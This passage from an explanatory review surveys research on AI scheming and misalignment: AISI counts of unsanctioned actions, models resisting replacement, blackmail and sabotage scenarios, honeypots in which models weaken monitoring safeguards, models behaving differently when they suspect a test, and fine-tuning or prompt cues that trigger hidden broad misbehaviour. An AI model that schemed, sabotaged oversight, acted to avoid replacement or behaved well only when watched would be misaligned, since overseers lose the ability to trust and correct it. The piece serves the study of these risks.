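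A good human assistant might well have done the same. However, Marcus was busy and the order was urgent, so a delay might have had the same effect as a refusal. Some of Sonnet's reasoning is also less innocent than its message, since at one point it decides not to send the email at all. The researchers still think that such reasoning isn't obviously misaligned, and that a model may have good reason to ask for clarification when the people around it disagree. When goals didn't conflict, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email.

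Of Opus 4.5's 532 recorded cases of unsanctioned behaviour, 344 came from this environment. When the researchers repeated their analysis without it and three others in which the meaning of the behaviour was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. The apparent trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflicts therefore depends heavily on whether one counts asking for clarification as misbehaviour.

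Other cases are also doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 once said that a security incident was a test and refused to take part, which counted as unsanctioned because it hadn't reported the incident. In the environment where an AI reviews copies of itself, many models failed to read all the transcripts. Llama 3.3 70B did the wrong thing there in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, which looks more like incompetence than an attempt to protect its copies.

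The study therefore answers some of the criticisms from 2025 better than others. It replaces anecdotes with counts, has real controls and uses cautious language. But the researchers admit that they never produced an explicit account of what a model believes about its situation and what it is trying to achieve. Without one, it is hard to say which of these actions are evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues had made the same complaint about earlier work.

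### What the separate baselines leave out

The study measures how changes in context affect a given model's behaviour. It does not show whether the model or the context matters more, because each model-environment pair has its own baseline, b.

In one environment where an AI can leak a company's intellectual property, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 89 per cent of runs, while GPT-5 never did so in 734 runs. The regression puts this difference into the two baselines, so none of it counts towards what the 12 features explain. The separate baselines also absorb the average differences between environments. The finding that strategic and other features have about equal weight is therefore a comparison between two parts of the context. It is not evidence that context explains the behaviour, or that half of the behaviour comes from the model.

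The separate baselines were a sensible choice because the researchers wanted to know what a threat does to a model, and didn't want the answer to depend on which models misbehaved most. They have published their transcripts and code, so others can use the same data to study models and contexts.

We can roughly split the variance using the published counts, by taking the rate for each of the 253 pairs, weighting the pairs equally, and following the method in the example of models A and B. The model accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance, the environment for 31 per cent and the interaction for 54 per cent. The researchers warn that some models may just have been confused in two environments, the review of copies and a task that involves summarising security incidents. Without those two, the model accounts for about 32 per cent, the environment for 22 per cent and the interaction for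 45 per cent.

Removing two of the 11 environments reverses whether model or environment explains more of the variation. The interaction between them explains the most either way, because different models misbehave in different environments. A ranking of models based on one environment would therefore be of little use for predicting their ranking in the others. GPT-5 mini failed in 83 per cent of runs of the summarising task and hardly ever elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in only 17 per cent of runs of that task but in about 90 per cent of runs in two of the environments adapted from the blackmail scenario.

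This calculation treats each environment as one context, although the environments also differ in what they count as misbehaviour. A fuller reanalysis could compare changes within each environment, for example by comparing the effect of adding a rule with the effect of switching models. It could also estimate how much each feature's effect varies between models. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar approach, but say that it would need many more environments to give precise answers. Someone could also reread the purchasing transcripts to separate requests for clarification from refusals. But no reanalysis can show how often these situations arise in real use, because the researchers chose the frequencies.

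### When models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, also makes it harder to apply such results to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues searched a sample of transcripts for signs of it. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 30 per cent of the runs they checked, but seemed convinced in only 5 per cent. They found no clear cases among the models from other companies whose reasoning they could read. The data were too weak to show whether suspicion changed how often a model misbehaved.

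A transcript that never mentions a test also isn't good evidence that the model failed to recognise one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights and found in each an internal signal that distinguishes test questions from ordinary user requests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the signal's accuracy was above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 94 per cent of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which responses showed any. The signal may partly reflect the style of the questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

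Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often. If a model's stated suspicion can differ from its internal signals, a model that said nothing might have posed the same problem without anyone noticing.

To find out how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary the suspicion and keep the request the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) at Microsoft did this with three public models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They located internal signals linked to talk of being tested, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken those signals. They gave the models 150 harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript. Each request came in two versions, one naming a real institution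 and the other an obviously invented one. The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with.

| Model and request | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real name | 36 | 29 | 56 |
| QwQ, invented name | 70 | 53 | 85 |
| Qwen3, real name | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3, invented name | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Distill-Qwen, real name | 12 | 9 | 28 |
| Distill-Qwen, invented name | 21 | 15 | 40 |

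Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the researchers weakened its awareness of being tested, which fits the common worry that a model will behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. The other two models complied more when their awareness was stronger, perhaps because a forged document seems harmless in an exercise. Evaluators therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

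There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Editing the weights may have changed more than test awareness, and Qwen3's compliance rose at least slightly whichever way it was edited. On two broader sets of harmful requests, the researchers saw no significant change in compliance, though their automated judge may have missed partial refusals. But the difference between real and invented names doesn't depend on editing. All three unedited models complied nearly twice as often when the name was invented, a large effect for such a small change of context.

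### Tests in Google's own code

A different approach is to make the test so much like ordinary work that there are few signs it is a test. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests that Google DeepMind ran in the code its own alignment researchers use. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that lures attackers so that defenders can study them. Here the lure was an ordinary coding task that gave the model a chance to weaken a safeguard, such as software that monitors models like itself. The researchers planted no flaws in the code.

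None of the three Gemini models tested schemed without special prompting. Models sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the researchers added prompts that encouraged them to think about their situation or pursue goals, prompts that gave them a hidden goal, or both. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the team's own account of the work, reports that without a hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts that encouraged agency. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview needed much more encouragement and often ignored the added goals.

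Both context and model mattered here too. Adding a prompt produced scheming that was otherwise absent, but the same prompts affected one Gemini model far more than another. Models rarely suspected they were being tested, and the added prompts caused most of that suspicion. When models thought someone was testing their ability to scheme, they were more likely to scheme.

The team also ran a larger set of simulated tasks, in which Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 per cent of the time, rising to 8 per cent when the AI running the simulation tried to provoke them. In one scenario, removing a threat of replacement cut sabotage from 6.2 to 0.2 per cent. The researchers attribute much of the misbehaviour to role-playing in situations the models recognised as fictional, and to pursuing a task so eagerly that they ignored unstated limits. The second cause seems more likely to carry over to real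 work, because it doesn't require the model to think the situation is fictional.

A reader asked whether the risk would change if people avoided the phrases that trigger sabotage. One of the researchers replied that a model too sensitive to such phrases is in effect misaligned, since people will never avoid them all. This repeats the dispositional reply and adds a practical argument. Even a company that controls its own system prompt can't control every email, document and web page its agent will read.

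*AutoHoney* (2026) describes similar tests in four codebases used in real products, with models that the researchers had given conflicting goals. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat and the scope of the task strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than having one, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. Models usually schemed less when they recognised the test, though some still schemed.

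These results agree with the AISI study that goals and conflicts make misbehaviour more likely, which suggests that this finding doesn't depend on one team's fictional offices. The agreement doesn't extend to the rates of misbehaviour. AISI's models misbehaved in 21 per cent of all runs, but the researchers had designed the environments to produce misbehaviour after early versions typically produced none. The Gemini models did not misbehave in this way in Google's code until someone prompted them to.

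## Six models in four kinds of software wrapper

The AISI study used a separate baseline for each pair of model and environment, so it could not compare the influence of the model with that of the context. Gringras, a doctor studying public health at Harvard, made this comparison possible for one part of the context, the scaffold, by putting the same questions to six models in four software set-ups. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

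The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. In the simplest set-up, direct access, the model received a question and answered it. The other three set-ups were scaffolds:

- ReAct let the model alternate between reasoning and using a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
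- The critic scaffold had a second copy of the model review the answer for errors and bias, after which the first copy could revise it once.
- Map-reduce had the model split the question into sub-questions, which separate calls to the model ("workers") answered without seeing the original. A final call combined their answers.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social prejudice by asking which person in a short passage did something. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, users describe themselves and their opinions, then ask what the model thinks. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones that sound dangerous.

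After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results because an older Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake. Overall, 75.9 per cent of answers were safe with direct access, 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 per cent with the critic and 68.6 per cent with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic made almost no difference on average, while map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

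### Reading the variance table

Gringras then split the variance in the answers between the benchmark, the model, the scaffold and their interactions.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Residual | 77.6 |

The benchmark matters most because some tests are much harder or stricter than others. With direct access, 91 per cent of answers on BBQ were safe, compared with 34 per cent on the sycophancy test.

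The model's own share is 1.5 per cent. With direct access, Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 85 per cent of the time and Llama 4 did so 67 per cent of the time. The interaction between model and benchmark has a slightly larger share, 1.9 per cent, because the gaps between models, and sometimes their ranking, change from one benchmark to another.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the benchmark. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by about 19 points but raised them on the refusal test by about 8. Scaffold effects vary less by model than by benchmark, but some differences between models are large. Averaged over the benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek by more than 15 points each and changed those of Llama 4 and Gemini by less than one point. The scaffold's own share, 0.5 per cent, reflects its average effect across both models and benchmarks.

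The residual is so large because every answer counts as either safe or unsafe. Even if a model were exactly 75 per cent safe on every benchmark and in every scaffold, its individual answers would still vary, and all of that variance would be residual. The residual also includes the three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, which is about 0.8 per cent.

This is also how a fall of 7.3 points can account for half a per cent of the variance. The average scores in the four set-ups are between 1 and 5 points from their mean, and the variance between them is about 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual answers have a variance of about 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19, which is more than 200 times as large.

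Either side of the dispute could cite this table. The model explains three times as much of the variance as the scaffold. But if the benchmark counts as context, because it is outside the weights, context explains ten times as much as the model.

### What the averages hide

The scaffold greatly affected scores for some combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the critic scaffold raised DeepSeek's score by 9.7 points and the map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 37.8, a difference of 47.5 points with the same weights and questions.

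On the sycophancy test, the same scaffold had opposite effects on different models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
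| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, because Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4 rose by 18.8. Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 38 points with direct access to 2.4 with map-reduce. A company that read only the bottom row would not see that map-reduce is harmful for Opus.

If we split the variance between the 20 model averages in this table as we did for models A and B, the model accounts for about 79 per cent, the scaffold for less than 1 per cent and their interaction for 20 per cent. The model's share is much larger than the 1.5 per cent in the full analysis because this calculation covers one benchmark and uses averages, which removes the variation between individual answers.

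To explain why the models shifted in opposite directions, Gringras examined the sub-questions they wrote. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent otherwise. Opus's sub-questions mentioned such details for half of the questions, and Llama's for a quarter. This is only a correlation, and Gringras didn't plan the analysis in advance. But it shows why model and context are hard to separate in some scaffolds. The model writes the workers' instructions, which are part of their context, so its tendencies can affect its behaviour through the context it creates for itself.

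### The missing answer options

Scores barely changed as the scaffolds became more complex until map-reduce, where they dropped sharply. Gringras had expected a gradual decline. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which Gringras posted in February 2026, describes finding a likely reason for the drop by accident while tracing what each call to the model received.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. When a model split up a question, it nearly always left out the answer options. Half of the questions that Gringras traced had options, but only eight of the 423 inputs to workers contained any. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which still included the options, had to match their answers to an option.

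To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options to every worker and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

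Restoring the options recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Opus, between 40 and 66 per cent for the next three models and nothing for Llama. The February post concluded that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The more cautious October version of the paper says the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from format and how much from reasoning, because adding the options also changed the workers' prompts in other ways.

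Two smaller tests also suggest that the problem came from what this scaffold left out. Asking models to reason at length without splitting up the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, so extra reasoning alone was not the cause. Gringras also tried a map-reduce scaffold from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. In that version, the workers see the original question too. On 50 BBQ questions, it lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version.

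Much of the apparent effect of context was therefore a change in what the test measured. Question format can also change how models compare. Gringras gave five of the models 70 of the sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open form. GPT-5.2 did best on multiple choice, resisting the user's opinion 57 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus did best on open questions, with 75 per cent compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.2. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so some of the change may come from the scoring.

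This is a problem for both explanations. Much of the 7.3-point fall came from losing a list of options, so someone who favours context can't cite the whole fall as evidence that scaffolds make models less safe. GPT-5.2 appears less sycophantic than Opus on multiple-choice questions, but open questions reverse the order, so an argument for alignment can't rely on the multiple-choice scores alone.

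The fall still matters. If a clinic's scaffold left out a patient's allergies in the same way, the advice would be dangerous, and the scaffold's builders would need to fix it. Some failures under map-reduce are also troubling whatever their cause. When a BBQ passage didn't say who had done something, DeepSeek chose the prejudiced answer 2.7 per cent of the time with direct access and 28.9 per cent with map-reduce.

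In other cases, a lower safety score can mean that a model has become too cautious. Gringras ran a follow-up in which every scaffold made the same four calls but gave different instructions. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by between 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose passages contained the answer. With the strict instructions, models said that these questions had no clear answer 32 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent, which few people would describe as more prejudice.

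Bugs can also look like effects of context. In a side experiment, a scoring program counted the word "I" in replies such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of the answer option labelled I. This made two toolkits for building agents appear 48 points apart on a test of factual knowledge. After Gringras fixed the bug, the gap was 15 points.

### Why the model's share is small

The model's 1.5 per cent share does not show that alignment matters little. All six models are finished products that had already received some safety training, so the study compares well-trained models with one another. On BBQ with direct access, their scores were within 6.6 points of each other. If that is because every developer had trained its model to avoid prejudice, then alignment explains the high scores but hardly any of the differences between them. The model's share can be tiny even when better training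 would prevent a lot of harm, as in the example where a model much like B replaced model A.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found that models resemble each other. The values they expressed were strikingly uniform, whereas people's values varied substantially.

The 1.5 per cent also isn't a pure measure of alignment, since TruthfulQA, for example, tests knowledge too.

Gringras estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks would rank models if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether an overall safety score based on these tests would be almost useless or quite dependable.

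Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, which is a possible conflict of interest. Leaving Opus out reduces the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus.

### The same prompt on three models

The Oxford experiment shows more starkly how model and scaffold interact. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Their four scaffolds were just system prompts. The first was for an ordinary chatbot, the second told the model to ask for missing details, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The fourth told it to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways to check the answer.

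The table shows how much the models helped users check their answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. It covers the 12 questions that left out important details.

| Model | Ordinary | Ask for details | Propose a plan | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Opus got the maximum score on all 12 questions with the fourth prompt, while GPT-4o's average was the same with every prompt. Llama scored highest with the ordinary prompt, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. The model accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance between these 12 averages, the prompt for 19 per cent, and the interaction between the two for 63 per cent.

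The prompt that told models to propose a plan had similarly uneven results. It raised Opus's score from 0 to 1.5 on a separate 0-to-2 scale for how far users could steer the model's approach. Llama scored 0 in all 60 of its transcripts.

A company that tested the fourth prompt on Opus and then switched to GPT-4o to save money could lose its safeguard even if it kept the prompt the same. That is a problem for the view that deployers can make a product safe with any model by writing good instructions, and equally for the view that testing Opus with an ordinary prompt shows how helpful it is.

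Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on GPT-4o. It also measured whether models helped people check answers, not whether anyone came to harm. GPT-4o is much older than Opus 4.7 and may be worse at following such instructions, in which case some of the interaction reflects ability rather than alignment.

### From answers to actions

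For most of Gringras's questions, a model chooses an answer, even when it runs inside a scaffold. The scaffolds don't let it send an email or delete a file. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are a poor guide to what the same model would do as an agent.

Their target is a common type of safety test that describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge it or say what it would do. One such test tells the model that it is a babysitter and offers it two actions, keeping the child safe or exposing the child to something potentially lethal. To draw conclusions about agents from the answers, one has to assume that a model's responses to descriptions carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and give four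 reasons to doubt it:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the important facts in a short description. An agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds up its own course of action from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire typically ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
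- **Internal processing.** Scaffolds can add memory, planning and long reasoning, which change how the model arrives at a decision.

They illustrate the first difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent in the same position might see the fire safety policy, a discussion about lunch and a cheerful email announcing an upgrade. It would have to work out that the upgrade means its replacement, and nobody would suggest making a copy.

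Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite as evidence experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They also cite a study in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agent tasks. Anthropic explained the blackmail results similarly, saying that Claude 4's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

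Gringras's results are at most weak evidence against them. ReAct and the critic changed average scores by less than one point, but those scaffolds kept the original question and its options intact, so they changed little about the input or the available actions. The results don't show whether a model that answers questions well also acts well.

Models' self-descriptions can be unreliable even when no tools are involved. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models about their own habits, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the self-descriptions and the ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models were somewhat better at describing how wordy they are, with a correlation of 0.40. *Knowing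 But Not Doing* found only limited agreement between the values models endorse and those they express when deciding what to do in particular situations.

This argument undermines the use of questionnaire scores as a measure of alignment. It does not favour context over alignment as an explanation of harm, because a model that answers well but acts badly as an agent is less well aligned than its answers suggested. If the scores miss the tendencies that matter in agents, finding little relationship between the scores and harm does not show that alignment is unimportant.

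Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a way to check whether a safety test measures what it should. Researchers could train models to have a particular dangerous tendency, put them in various scaffolds and situations, and see whether the test detects the tendency.

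## Narrow training that makes a model misbehave only in some contexts

Researchers have already trained dangerous tendencies into models, though the best-known case was an accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, without mentioning it. The retrained model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it included "Humans should be enslaved by AI" in its reply, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that 20 per cent of its answers to unrelated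 questions were bad, compared with none of the original model's.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues included two controls. In the first, they trained the model on secure answers to the same requests. In the second, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. They suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions unless something in the request explains it.

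The test questions were the same for every model and only the training differed, so the misbehaviour came from the weights. In the second control, the same flawed code had different effects depending on what the user had asked for, so a model learns from more than the answers it imitates.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers didn't cause it. They found an internal signal, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening the signal made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Training on just 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the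 misalignment caused by insecure code.

### Remedies that pass the usual test

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues reported that such remedies can leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They asked retrained models the usual eight questions, with and without a cue from the training data. One cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The prompt contained no harmful request, but it resembled the programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

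| Training | Model | Without the cue | Cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | Python template | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | Python template | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0 | Python template | 0.4 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | Talk of preparing a class | 7.1 |

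Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The cue can also be a topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. With the right cue, the models went beyond bad recipes and showed the same broad misbehaviour as those in the original experiment.

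Mixing in good answers made the model look safe, but it still gave bad answers more than a fifth of the time under the template. Training on good answers afterwards worked far better, leaving 0.4 per cent of answers bad, or about one in 250, all from two of the eight questions. The result for teaching requests also depends on the model, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent with the same cue. So the second control in the original experiment mostly holds for the model Betley and colleagues used, but less well for GPT-4.1.

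These results all come from small-scale fine-tuning, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further safety training on chats removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Anthropic attributed the blackmail results to a similar gap between chats and agent tasks.

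### Why an observer would blame the prompt

Suppose a company uses the GPT-4o from the first row of the table and knows nothing about its training. The model behaves well for months. Then an engineer adds the Python template, and users who ask open-ended questions start getting vicious answers. When the engineer removes the template, the vicious answers stop. The weights never changed, so the company would reasonably conclude that the prompt caused the problem.

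It would be right that the template set off the misbehaviour. But the original GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers with the same template:

| Model | No system prompt | Python template |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code | under 0.4 | 22.3 |

If we split the variance between these four cells as we did for models A and B, the model, the prompt and their interaction each account for about a third. Any nonzero number in the last cell would give each exactly a third if the other three cells were zero. A tester who saw only the bottom row would attribute all the misbehaviour to the prompt, one who saw only the right-hand column would attribute it all to the training, and one who saw only the left-hand column would find nothing to explain.

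The company could have found out by running the same prompt on the model from before the fine-tuning, if it had access to that version. Trying the prompt on other models would also help. If a harmless-looking prompt makes only one model misbehave, that is a reason to suspect that model's training.

Finding the cue in advance is harder, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Someone who has the training data can at least narrow the search. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any retraining, they measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the model's internal representations. After retraining, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations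 of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures are for the layer that predicted harmfulness best, so they somewhat overstate the relationship.

The dispositional reply needs predictions like this one to avoid explaining everything after the fact. The measurement predicts the contexts in which a model will behave badly before anyone has seen it do so. It also suggests that there is no sharp distinction between broad and conditional misalignment. Even ordinary emergent misalignment is stronger in some contexts than in others, and Betley and colleagues had already seen GPT-4o's misalignment rate rise from 20 to 65 per cent when they made the questions look more like programming tasks.

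### Bad examples in the prompt, with no retraining

A prompt can also produce broad misbehaviour in a model without retraining. Afonin and colleagues showed this by putting examples of narrow bad behaviour in the prompt and then asking about something else. However, their prompts exposed the model to harmful text and also laid that text out as a series of questions and answers with the last answer left blank, which encourages the model to continue in the same way.

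*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of how it is presented. The researchers presented the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports either as example answers or as documents to consult, then asked 64 other questions. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with the example answers than with the documents for financial advice, and 32 points higher for sports. With the documents, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. When one question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad, Gemini told them to cut off their social support and sink or swim after seeing the example answers, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community after seeing the documents.

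Further tests compared prompts with and without a request to continue in the same style and attitude. When Gemini was shown a log of the assistant's earlier bad answers without this request, 3.9 per cent of its new answers were misaligned. Adding the request raised this to 52 per cent. For documents, it raised the rate from zero to 68 per cent. The request had no effect when the advice was safe, so the high rates depended on both the harmful content and the request.

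Even then, only some models were susceptible. Gemini and Grok 4.1 showed clear effects, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker one when the examples were false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. When asked to continue, Gemini copied the bad advice whether it appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers or as the output of a tool. But Grok copied bad financial advice 35 per cent of the time when it appeared in its own earlier answers, and less than 2 per cent of the time when it came from a tool.

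This is better evidence for the context explanation than the Python template is. Nobody had altered the weights, the harmful material was visible in the prompt, and the deployer could fix the problem. A system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence cut misalignment from 40–56 per cent to zero. But the same prompt had no effect on three of the six models named above, so the deployer's choice of model still mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues also accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain the pattern. A model that follows instructions will give bad advice when told to continue doing so, which is a different fault from holding bad values.

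### Good training data with bad results

Emergent misalignment arises from training data that is bad in some narrow way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* gives a reason to doubt that filtering out bad data is enough to prevent misalignment. Its training examples were acceptable in the contexts where they appeared. The researchers checked them with a language model and removed those that failed, usually less than 1 per cent.

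Four small models were trained on 1,000 examples about choosing animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. Their rates of misaligned answers to questions about fairness between men and women rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent. Examples that encouraged people to keep and share research data raised misalignment on questions about users' private data from at most 2.4 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent. The effect on physical safety was smaller, especially for the two Llama models, which already gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time.

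Scores on general alignment tests barely moved, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss the change. Fifty good answers about private data fixed the privacy problem, which 4,000 general safety examples had failed to fix. But a developer would have to know that the problem involved private data to use this remedy.

The researchers traced the confusion to the models' internal representations. Before training, the models already represented questions about animals and questions about people similarly, probably because the questions had a similar structure. Training that changed how a model processed one type of question therefore changed how it processed the other. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

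The test questions were deliberately very similar to the training examples, so the rates show that this behaviour can happen, but not how often it does. But there is some evidence from Dolly, a popular existing collection of training data. The researchers picked out 391 examples in which the right answer was to prefer one option over others, such as a question about which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these made the models more likely to discriminate between groups of people than training on 391 random examples from Dolly.

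Context confusion is almost the reverse of conditional misalignment. The fish-recipe model tied its bad behaviour too closely to a context that shouldn't have mattered, while the animal-breeding models failed to tie an acceptable behaviour to the context that made it acceptable. In both cases, the models learned in training how to respond to the kind of question that led to the failure, although a company could attribute the failure to the model being asked the wrong kind of question.

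### Asking for bad behaviour during training

If the request that comes with a bad answer affects what a model learns from it, developers might be able to use this on purpose. Two October 2025 papers with the same main title tested a way to do this, called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model.

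In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. Their explanation is that training changes a model to make the example answers more likely, so if the prompt already makes Spanish likely, there is less pressure to change the model's habits in general.

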